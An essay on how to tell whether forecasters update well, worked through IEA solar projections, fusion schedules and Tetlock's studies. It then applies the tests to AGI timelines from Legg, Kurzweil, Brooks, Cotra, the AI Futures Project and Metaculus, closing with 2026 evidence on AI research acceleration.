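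The table compares several of these forecasts with what happened. The 2010 figure comes from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), the 2012 and 2013 figures from the Indian magazine Down To Earth, and the 2015 figure from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics to again highlight IEA's unrealistic renewable scenarios*. The last two come from PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* and *Solar PV to contribute more than half of new power capacity* (2023).

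| Year of forecast | Solar capacity the agency expected the world to add | What the world added |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Less than 10 GW a year | 99 GW in 2017 |
| 2012 | 15 GW in 2015 | 52 GW in 2015 |
| 2013 | 29 GW in 2018 | About 108 GW in 2018 |
| 2015 | Less than the 2013 amount every year until at least 2035 | A record amount in 2015 |
| 2020 | Just over 90 GW in 2020, down from 109 GW in 2019 | About 135 GW in 2020 |
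| 2023 | 500 GW in 2030 | 593 GW in 2024 |

Analysts count solar capacity in slightly different ways, but the differences are small compared with most of these errors.

The agency changed its numbers every year but kept its model, so a journalist who looked only at the numbers would say it had updated. The invented physicist Ana did the opposite when she kept her date for fusion power and replaced her model. An observer can check for an unchanged model by comparing the growth assumptions in successive forecasts instead of the totals.

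The errors overlap, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. A forecaster who in 2012 fails to foresee a change in Chinese policy in 2013 will be too low for 2014, 2015 and every year after that, all because of one surprise. But a forecaster who makes a new forecast each year has a new chance to learn each time. Suppose that in 2002 she was 90% sure that the market would stay flat, and that a year of strong growth is only 1.5 times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. After six such years, her confidence in a flat market should fall to 44%. If the ratio is 3, her confidence should fall to 50% after two years and 10% after four. Even someone with good reasons to assume a flat market in 2002 should have stopped doing so well before 2015.

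### The agency's defence

A spokesperson told DW that the Outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". The scenario that critics usually cite describes what would happen if governments kept roughly their existing policies. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, made the same argument in 2015, in remarks that pv magazine printed. He said the agency would raise its numbers if governments increased their support for solar the following year. He added that its projections for wind and hydropower had been accurate, as had its solar projections in a separate scenario that assumed strong climate policy.

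Governments increased their support for solar. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* points out that China raised its 2020 solar target from the 1.8 GW it set in 2008 to 105 GW by the end of 2016. If a forecast assumes one set of policies and governments adopt another, the outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong.

That explains some of the error, but not why the agency forecast flat annual installations. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, energy researcher Jonathan Koomey asks why growth would suddenly stop if governments kept the policies that had produced ten years of rapid growth. The price of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25% each time total production doubled. The world had about 400 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2017, so adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply the total by six and cut the price roughly in half.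 The agency was in effect assuming that people would buy no more panels per year at half the price. Koomey suspects that its model may contain arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid can take.

The agency's other publications also weaken the defence. Its shorter-range reports, which it does call forecasts, gave a figure for 2020 that was about a third too low, although the pandemic was an unusual reason to expect a bad year. Its scenarios for strong climate policy were cautious too. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who studied every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, noted in a pv magazine column that annual installations in the 2022 net-zero scenario peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world installed 593 GW in 2024 without following that scenario.

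The agency was right, however, to be wary of extending the curve. It calculated that if the market kept growing by 27% a year, the world would add more than 200 GW in 2020, which it thought would require an enormous expansion. The world actually added about 135 GW that year. By 2024, installations had overtaken the same curve, which gives about 530 GW for that year. In 2018, a forecaster could reasonably have rejected the curve and still seen that zero growth was a poor central estimate.

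Other forecasters were too low as well. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that even Greenpeace underestimated solar growth. In 2009 Greenpeace predicted 921 GW by 2030, but the world already had 1,419 GW in 2023. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that forecasts by the research firm BloombergNEF had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it. Forecasters with opposite sympathies all erred in the same direction partly because the growth really was surprising. Differences in growth rates also compound. Creutzig gives 19% a year as an example of the growth the agency expected, while the actual average from 1998 to 2010 was 38%. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies capacity by almost 6 and the second by 25.

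The agency may eventually be right about a flat market. Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030* reports that in one scenario in the agency's 2025 Outlook, annual installations stay near the current level of about 540 GW until 2035. Recent policy changes in China and the United States are slowing solar growth, so this time there is a specific reason to expect a flat market. But if the market does level off, that won't show the agency was right to expect it every year since 2002.

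### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), he checked whether forecasters' successive revisions are correlated. If someone who has just raised her forecast is likely to raise it again, she should have raised it further the first time.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) set out the reasoning in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly forecasts one quantity, such as inflation in December 2030, until the true figure comes out. Her error today equals the sum of the revisions she has yet to make. If she is using her information well, she can't predict her error, so she can't predict her next revision from her last one. Her forecasts should approach the true figure irregularly, because each revision reflects only new information.

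In this invented example, two forecasters predict how many hydrogen ferries will be in service in 2030:

| Year | First forecaster | Revision | Second forecaster | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2021 | 104 | +4 | 114 | +14 |
| 2022 | 112 | +8 | 122 | +8 |
| 2023 | 118 | +6 | 110 | −12 |
| 2024 | 128 | +10 | 108 | −2 |
| 2025 | 134 | +6 | 134 | +26 |

To apply a simple version of the test, multiply each revision by the one before it, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squares of the earlier revisions. For the first forecaster this gives

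(4×8 + 8×6 + 6×10 + 10×6) / (4² + 8² + 6² + 10²) = 200/216 = 0.93.

Two forecasters both started at 100 and reached 134, but only the first seems to have been slow to absorb old news. When she raises her forecast by 10, an observer should expect her to add about 9 more the following year. For the second forecaster, the corresponding ratio is −12/408, or −0.03, so her last revision gives almost no information about her next one.

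An ordinary correlation coefficient would not detect this, because it is based on how far each revision is from the forecaster's own average. The first forecaster's revisions average +6.8, and small variations around that average can look random. A good forecaster's revisions should average zero, so Bakhshi and colleagues test for a non-zero average as well as for correlation.

Five revisions in the same direction don't prove that a forecaster is updating too slowly, because if revisions are independent and equally likely to go up or down, there is a 1 in 16 chance that five in a row will go the same way. Nordhaus used many more revisions, to forecasts of economic growth, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of his 51 tests. In an earlier study of about 1,200 revisions, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984),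 Nordhaus and Durlauf concluded that forecasters process news slowly and seem to avoid large, sudden changes that would make them look inconsistent. Bob's revisions would show the same pattern, because he lowered his 75% estimate of the chance of a recession slowly to protect his reputation.

The IEA's forecasts from the early 2020s also moved in one direction. In May 2021 it forecast nearly 40% more growth in wind and solar for that year than it had a year earlier, and it had raised its forecast by 25% in the previous six months alone, according to *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021). If both percentages refer to 2021 and the first forecast is set at 100, the series is 100, 112, 140, with revisions of +12 and +28. That is only one pair of revisions, but Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* implies that the agency also raised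 its longer forecast by about 38% in 2021 and 28% in 2022. The agency attributed the second increase to new policies that followed the energy crisis, which nobody could have expected it to include a year earlier. In 2025 it cut its forecast by 5%, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*, so its revisions don't always go up.

### When correlated revisions are innocent

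Averaging several people's forecasts can produce correlated revisions even if every individual revises perfectly. Suppose half of a panel hears some news in January and raises its forecasts by 10, and the other half hears it in February and does the same. The panel's average rises by 5 in January and 5 again in February, although everyone reacted as soon as they heard the news. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collects results that fit this explanation. For forecasts of economic growth, the figure corresponding to 0.93 in the ferry example was about 0.3 for panel averages but only 0.09 for individual forecasters.

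A forecaster may also be learning that the world has changed. Bakhshi and colleagues studied the average forecasts of about 70 fund managers for British inflation in seven years. The forecasts for six of those years were mostly too high. The managers had lived through high inflation, and Britain had only recently changed how it controlled inflation, so it was reasonable for them to take some time to believe that the change would last. Unlike their errors, their revisions showed no clear correlation once the researchers allowed for the same news affecting forecasts for several years at once.

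A run of revisions in one direction can also be the predictable drift of a rational forecast, as when a deadline approaches and the predicted event hasn't happened. The test can detect a correlation between revisions but can't identify its cause. Franses and colleagues show that different mixtures of a statistical model and a forecaster's own intuition can produce the same result.

A test for correlated revisions can catch a forecaster who updates too slowly, but not one who never updates, because she has no revisions to correlate. An observer has to use her errors and missed checkpoints instead.

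### Missed checkpoints

One example is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff. When it started in 2018, its founders hoped to put fusion power on the grid in about 15 years, or around 2033, and planned to have a test reactor called SPARC running by 2025. The company later moved SPARC to 2027, but in 2025 it was still promising a commercial plant in the early 2030s.

How much the delay moves the final date depends on its cause. If SPARC was late because of a single problem that won't recur, the plant should arrive two years late, in 2035. If it was late because everything in fusion takes longer than the founders thought, the whole schedule should stretch at the same rate. Seven years of planned work took nine, so 15 years will take about 19, which gives 2037. The company can still keep its original date if it left some slack in the schedule, or if it can design the plant while SPARC is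 being finished. An observer can check the original schedule for slack. If the forecaster first mentions slack after missing the checkpoint, she should move her date.

A missed checkpoint doesn't show that a forecaster should have revised her forecast if she thought she would probably miss it. Someone who gave a test reactor a 40% chance of running by 2025 learns much less from the delay than someone who gave it 95%.

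### A deadline that recedes

People have joked for decades that fusion power is always thirty years away. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. No company had sold fusion electricity to a grid by late 2026. Helion, an American company, has the nearest prominent deadline. It agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant due to start in 2028.

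An observer can measure how fast a deadline recedes by dividing the number of years it has moved by the number of years that have passed. A result of 0 means that the date has stayed fixed, and a result of 1 means that the event is as far away as ever. ITER, a large international test reactor in France, has published enough schedules for this calculation:

| Year of schedule | Planned start with full fusion fuel | Years still to wait |
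|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2039 | 15 |

ITER's target date slipped 12 years in 14 years of work, a rate of 0.86 years per year, so the wait shortened by only two years. ITER will not generate electricity, so anyone who expects commercial plants to follow from it has to expect them even later.

Kurzweil's date for unbounded life expectancy has receded faster than time has passed. He defines this as the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In 2001 he expected it within ten years. In 2016, the date of the latest forecast Luu had seen, he expected it by 2029. The predicted date had slipped 18 years in 15, a rate of 1.2, and the wait had grown from 10 years to 13. Luu describes this as characteristic of many of Kurzweil's predictions.

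A forecaster can be rational even if her predicted date keeps receding. Suppose she thinks a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, however long people have been waiting. Her median date, by which she gives it a 50% chance, is then always about 13.5 years away, so it recedes by one year per year. If she is also unsure how hard the problem is, it should recede faster. In Epoch AI's model, where each failed year makes success look less likely, a forecaster who starts with a 1 in 100 chance for the first year should move her median back by two years for every year that passes.

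Such a forecaster can't also claim that steady progress is bringing the event closer. If she predicts a date by extending a trend, each year of that trend should bring her nearer to it, and a rate close to 1 means that the trend is slower than she thought or isn't leading where she expected. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast, for example, extended a trend in which he said medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, with the gains growing exponentially. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and only 0.1 in longer-lived groups, whose gains are the most relevant to extreme old age. Anyone could have checked this in 2001, so the forecast was weak before its first deadline passed.

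Fusion researchers have a better excuse for missed dates, because some of them said what the dates depended on. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration plant as early as 1990 if the government spent as much as researchers could usefully absorb, and possibly never under the plan's smallest budget. Spending later fell below even that budget, so the failure to build a plant by 1990 is weak evidence about whether the planners understood fusion. They would not have this excuse if they had predicted 1990 without conditions and only brought up funding later.

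### A target redefined after the fact

In December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that by 2025 a fusion experiment would produce more energy than it used. That forecast was right if we count only the energy that reached the capsule, but badly wrong if we count the about 300 megajoules that the lasers drew from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the fusion released.

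To check whether a forecaster is changing what counts as fulfilling her forecast, an observer can ask what readers would have expected to see when she made it. Physicists reading about laser experiments would probably have understood her to mean the energy that reached the capsule, while newspaper readers reading about cheap electricity would have expected a machine that could at least power itself.

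A later clarification isn't always an attempt to avoid admitting a miss. Kurzweil explained that he meant people's remaining life expectancy, not life expectancy at birth, but neither had become unbounded by 2011, so his forecast was wrong either way. A clarification is more suspicious if it turns a miss into a hit than if it makes the forecast harder to fulfil. A forecaster who has found a better definition can use it for a new forecast and let people score the old one as she wrote it.

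### Excuses that would fit any outcome

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond when they turn out wrong. He gathered about 29,000 predictions on politics and economics from 284 experts. Before the outcome was known, he asked some of them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely various outcomes were if their view was right and if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate from these answers how far they should have changed their minds.

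Suppose an expert was 80% confident in her view of a dictatorship. She thought the regime had a 90% chance of surviving five years if she was right and a 30% chance if her rivals were. If the regime falls within that time, the likelihood ratio is 10% to 70%, or one seventh, so her confidence should drop from 80% to about 36%. If she drops only to 70%, she has made less than a quarter of the change her own estimates imply.

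Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong generally updated their beliefs much less than their own earlier answers required, while those who had been right were more willing to update. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were the most reluctant. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add in *Forecasting Tournaments* that experts with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to resist admitting mistakes. In the Good Judgment Project, too, reacting too little to news was a bigger problem than reacting too much.

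Some of the experts defended their failed forecasts by arguing that the conditions they had assumed never came about, or that an outside shock had interfered. Others said that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Communists to keep power could point out that hardliners attempted a coup in 1991 and might have succeeded with better planning. Another common defence was that the forecast was wrong only about timing, and the event would still happen eventually.

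Any of these defences may be true in a particular case. One test is whether the expert also applies them to her successes. If an unexpected shock excuses her failed forecasts, she should not take credit for a forecast that came true only because of one. In Tetlock's study, experts who were right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

The IEA's argument about policy needs a similar test. Whether solar grows faster or slower than the agency expected, it can attribute the difference to changes in government policy. Rerunning the old model with the policies that governments actually adopted would show whether policy was the reason. If the model still projects too little solar power, something else was wrong with it.

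The defense that a forecast was "just off on timing" is harder to dismiss for technology than for politics, since even good trend forecasts can miss a date by several years. But it becomes less plausible as the delay grows. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident in her account of how a technology will develop. If she is right, the technology has a 70% chance of arriving by 2020 and a 95% chance by 2030. If she is wrong, the chances are 10% and 20%. If 2020 passes without it, her confidence should fall to 33%, which still leaves a reasonable chance that she was only wrong about the date. If 2030 passes too, it should fall to about 9%.

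A forecaster can legitimately argue that a technology is merely late if she said in advance that it might well be, and if the delay is within the range she gave. Her argument is stronger if her checkpoints are being met in the right order, only more slowly. She should also lower her confidence because of the delay, and name a date after which she would accept that her account was wrong. If she had forecast 2020 with near-certainty, she can't claim afterwards that she had allowed for later dates.

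## Applying the tests to long-held forecasts of human-level AI

Since around 2000, Shane Legg and Ray Kurzweil have expected human-level AI before 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects it around 2200. They define human-level AI somewhat differently, so their forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Legg's 2028

Legg has kept 2028 as his date but used it for different statistics. In 2009, and again at the end of 2011, it was the average of his distribution, and 2025 was his most likely year. In his 2011 interview, in 2023 and in his latest remarks, it was the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The difference matters little, because the average and median of his 2011 curve are only about a year apart. That curve gave AGI a less than even chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence then did not mean the forecast had failed.

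It is harder to say whether the target stayed the same. In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. His "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, is a natural reading of "roughly human level". But if the 2011 term also meant matching the best scientists, the comparable forecast is roughly 2031 to 2034, because he allows another three to six years for full AGI.

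Legg has also proposed a demanding test for minimal AGI. The Decoder reports that a system would first have to pass a full set of typical human tasks. Human teams with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and it would succeed only if they found none. Few readers would have asked for that much in 2011, so Legg doesn't seem to be loosening the definition to keep his forecast date.

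Legg's 2011 checkpoint was an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, but nobody had built one by the end of 2019. Separate programs could recognise images, transcribe speech, control robot hands and translate text, but Legg had described a single system. The first close match was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, which used one network to play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It could not process sound, and it usually needed extra training for new tasks. Gato therefore only partly met the checkpoint, about two and a half years late.

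With the made-up probabilities used earlier for this checkpoint, the miss should have cut Legg's chance of AGI by 2028 from 56% to 30%. If the miss instead meant that everything was taking 30% longer than he thought, he should have moved his date from 2028 to about 2033. He could reply that a determined team might have combined the existing parts in 2019, but that nobody tried very hard. Language models also soon went far beyond the "basic" ability he had asked for, which was a good reason to bring the date forward again. A forecaster who published her credence every year would probably have reported a drop around 2020 and a recovery by 2023. Legg's public record shows neither, because he gave the same 50% in 2011 and 2023.

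His 2009 model did moderately well. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, and the first one in the official rankings did so in 2022. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill the cortex's role, which is arguably right if the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, counts. But he also thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, which looks wrong. As the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the improvement since 2020 has come from building giant data centres.

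### Kurzweil's 2029

Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so the two forecasts are not independent. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Kurzweil published the 2029 date in that book in 1999. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. In a Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the computer from a person. The bet uses a strict version in which three judges each spend two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people, and the computer must fool at least two of the judges. Kurzweil usually gives no probability for his date, but he accepted even stakes, which suggests he thought he had at least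 a 50% chance.

Kurzweil has kept the same year, but his descriptions of what will happen then differ. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he said computers would match and then exceed people "in the areas where humans are still superior today". In 2024, he described to Marcus AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. In 1999, it was reasonable to assume that a machine would need all those abilities to pass for human in conversation. Chatbots have weakened that assumption by conversing convincingly while still failing at plenty of ordinary work. Kurzweil could win the bet and still miss the forecast he described to Marcus, so observers should score them separately.

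Some people have already scored it. The Greek newspaper To Vima looked back in 2026 at a talk Kurzweil gave in Boston in 2008, and judged that his 2029 prediction "appears to be playing out with mathematical precision". A better check is what he expected along the way. These are some of the things his 1999 book predicted for 2019:

| What Kurzweil expected by 2019 | What had happened |
|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer matches the human brain, at 20 million billion calculations a second | Short by a factor of several hundred |
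| People mostly use speech and gestures with computers, and keyboards are rare | No |
| Automated driving systems on nearly all roads | No |
| Widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, which informed observers reject | Partly: a 2014 claim made headlines and experts dismissed it |
| People begin to have relationships with automated personalities | Barely: a few companion chatbots existed |

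The first row matters most, because Kurzweil's argument rests on the falling price of computing. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, cost about $10,000 and did about 300 trillion calculations a second at the low precision AI programs use. That is about a sixtieth of his figure at several times his price, even after inflation. If computing per dollar doubled every year, closing a 500-fold gap would take nine years. The $1,000 brain would then arrive in 2028, and the ten years he allowed between that and human-level AI would move his final date to 2038.

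He couldn't defend one particular date by answering that nobody knows how much computing the brain does. Estimates run from a trillion operations a second to more than a quintillion, so a cheap computer might already have matched it, but that range covers twenty doublings, or twenty years at one doubling a year.

AI advanced anyway because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres without waiting for a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000. To keep his 2029 forecast in 2019, Kurzweil needed to argue that more spending could make up for expensive chips. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right that growth in computing would lead to it, but wrong about an important step, the price of that computing.

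### Brooks and the case for much later

Brooks called Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for human-level AI "nonsense", according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). Brooks thought machines would only be as smart as a mouse by then, and that humanlike intelligence might arrive by 2200.

Both men had given their dates to the writer Martin Ford, who surveyed 23 prominent AI figures for his book *Architects of Intelligence*. According to an excerpt from the publisher, Packt, five declined to guess and most of the others wanted to stay anonymous. Kurzweil and Brooks agreed to be named, and theirs were the earliest and latest of the 18 guesses. The next earliest were 2036 and 2038. Readers could therefore put names only to the two most extreme guesses, which made the field look more polarised than it was.

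Brooks has been roughly consistent, but he was answering a different question from Kurzweil. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked him when computers would be as capable as the brain. He instead estimated when they would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and said it would take well over 100 years. A machine that did every educated person's cognitive work in 2029 would satisfy Kurzweil's definition, but Brooks could still deny that it was conscious.

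His dated predictions are easier to judge. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score it every year until 2050. Most entries give the earliest year he thought something could happen. He put an AI system with a continuous existence "at the level of a mouse" no earlier than 2030, and a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He did not expect a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of its own existence before 2050.

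In his latest annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his forecasts had mostly held up, but that he had been "a little too optimistic". He had expected more progress on robots that can help elderly people out of bed or carry a parcel from a van to a front door. He also described a mistake he nearly made in 2018, which was to predict when Bitcoin would fall to $200. He left that prediction out because he had no expertise in pricing Bitcoin.

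A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" comes true whether the event happens in 2028 or 2128, so a cautious forecaster can be right often this way. Brooks took more of a risk when he also gave a latest date. He expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, for instance, and that won't happen.

His grading is sometimes generous. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would be something researchers had already published papers on. He counts large language models (LLMs) as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear, so on a strict reading the prediction is still open.

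At other times Brooks grades himself strictly. He had expected companies to be selling a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, and he marked that as too optimistic even though some chatbots could already draw on a user's past conversations. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* also made one of his predictions easier to disprove. He had said that driverless taxis would not serve 50 big American cities before 2028. He now doubted that any taxi service was truly driverless, since people can still step in remotely, but he agreed to count those services anyway. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he is probably right even on the looser definition.

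The same post describes a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to arrive earlier than he predicted but are not what their promoters had promised. In these cases he claims his prediction was accurate. This is fair for a "flying car" with no wheels. For human-level AI, it could become an excuse that fits any outcome, because people will always be able to find some way the machine differs from what someone promised.

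Brooks expects slow progress mainly because, in his view, people confuse research with deployment. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software usually needs twenty years or more to spread, and that reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. His example is neural networks, which researchers first modelled in 1943 but which took over image recognition only in 2012.

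This supports his forecasts about cars and robots well, but it is a weaker argument about when a laboratory will build human-level AI, because that can happen decades before the economy changes. Brooks says that once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush" with major improvements every six months or so. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening all these cycles, Brooks replied that there was no reason to assume this time was different, and that the reader only wanted to feel chosen. Someone who responds to every report of faster progress this way assigns it a likelihood ratio of 1 before reading it.

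### Forecasters who changed their dates

Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* report was the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made several guesses, mostly based on the human brain, at how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, then estimated when someone could afford it. Epoch AI gives the report's median date as 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

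Alexander's review finds that she got most of the difficult parts right, including the huge growth in spending on data centres. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. She assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of an easy image-recognition task, and had said this was the part she had researched least.

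Taken together, Cotra's inputs implied that the effective computing power behind the best AI would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the growth still needed as about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold a year, that takes 12/log₁₀(3.6), or nearly 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it takes under 12, which moves the arrival date from about 2042 to about 2032. This calculation ignores any later slowdown in spending. In a fuller one, John Crox put the corrected figures into an updated version of Cotra's model and got 2030.

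Her 2022 revision was in the right direction, but not because she had found this error. She attributed the change mostly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. In a discussion of the review on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suspected that social pressure had shaped both her original date and her revision, and noted that none of her listed changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had used the only directly relevant study available, which left little room to steer the result. That answers the charge about the faulty input but doesn't explain why she revised other inputs first.

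She also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates, even with the same central estimate.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts much more often. Lifland and Kokotajlo's (2026) *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines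 Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. They took this to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group looked for the fault in its model but reached no firm conclusion. It had revised its forecasts twice that year and was still badly surprised, so frequent revision did not protect it from a mistaken model.

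Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods relied on data about a single company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the move was in the right direction but still put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. He complained that many people were updating late, since the companies had been describing faster progress for months.

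The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has moved furthest. In 2020 the median was about 2070, and it later moved to 2031, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The median combines many people's forecasts, so no single reason explains the change.

| Who | When they made the forecast | What they forecast | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Human-level AI around 2052 | First forecast |
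| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | More thought and discussion |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | AI was handling longer tasks sooner than he expected |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | New methods, little overall change |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |
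| Metaculus | 2020 | AGI about 50 years away | |
| Metaculus | Mid-2020s | 50% chance of AGI by 2031 | Many forecasters, no single reason |

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same event. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Metaculus, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Even Todd found in October that his March 2025 figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

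Most of these people have therefore moved towards Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts. But because of the reversal in 2025, someone who compared only 2020 with 2026 would wrongly conclude that the news had pointed the same way throughout.

### The evidence in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end.

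Armstrong and Sotala used this problem in 2012 as an example of progress that nobody can schedule. The proof is strong evidence against the view that machines could not contribute deep new ideas, or were centuries from doing so. It is weaker evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2028 or 2040, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check each attempt, so the AI can learn from a huge number of failures.

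In Legg's account, exceptional achievements come years after minimal AGI, but AI has now proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics while still failing at some ordinary tasks. His 2028 date may still be right, but minimal and full AGI no longer look like successive points on a single scale.

METR's evidence is more relevant to the dates. Its report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated how fast the company's models were improving on a combined score from many tests, mostly with clear goals and checkable results. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about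 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this was. The public version of the report leaves out much of the supporting evidence.

Suppose someone thought in October 2025 that human-level AI was ten years away at the old pace. It would arrive around the start of 2031 at 1.9 times that pace, in late 2034 at 1.1 times, and in early 2029 at 2.9 times. METR's finding therefore favours early dates, and Kurzweil's general claim that technology speeds up its own development over Brooks's fixed time scales. But the range is wide, and tests with clear goals leave out much of what people do at work.

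OpenAI's figures show that progress is still uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

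The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 87% of such tasks by the end of 2027 and 95% by July 2028, which fits Legg's date reasonably well. However, two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and these tasks take a few hours, while many jobs involve projects that last for months. A system that failed at three quarters of one common kind of programming task would also fail Legg's own test, because his teams would find the weakness almost immediately. The figures support forecasts that AI will take over research in the next few years more than forecasts that it will soon be as dependable as a person at everything.

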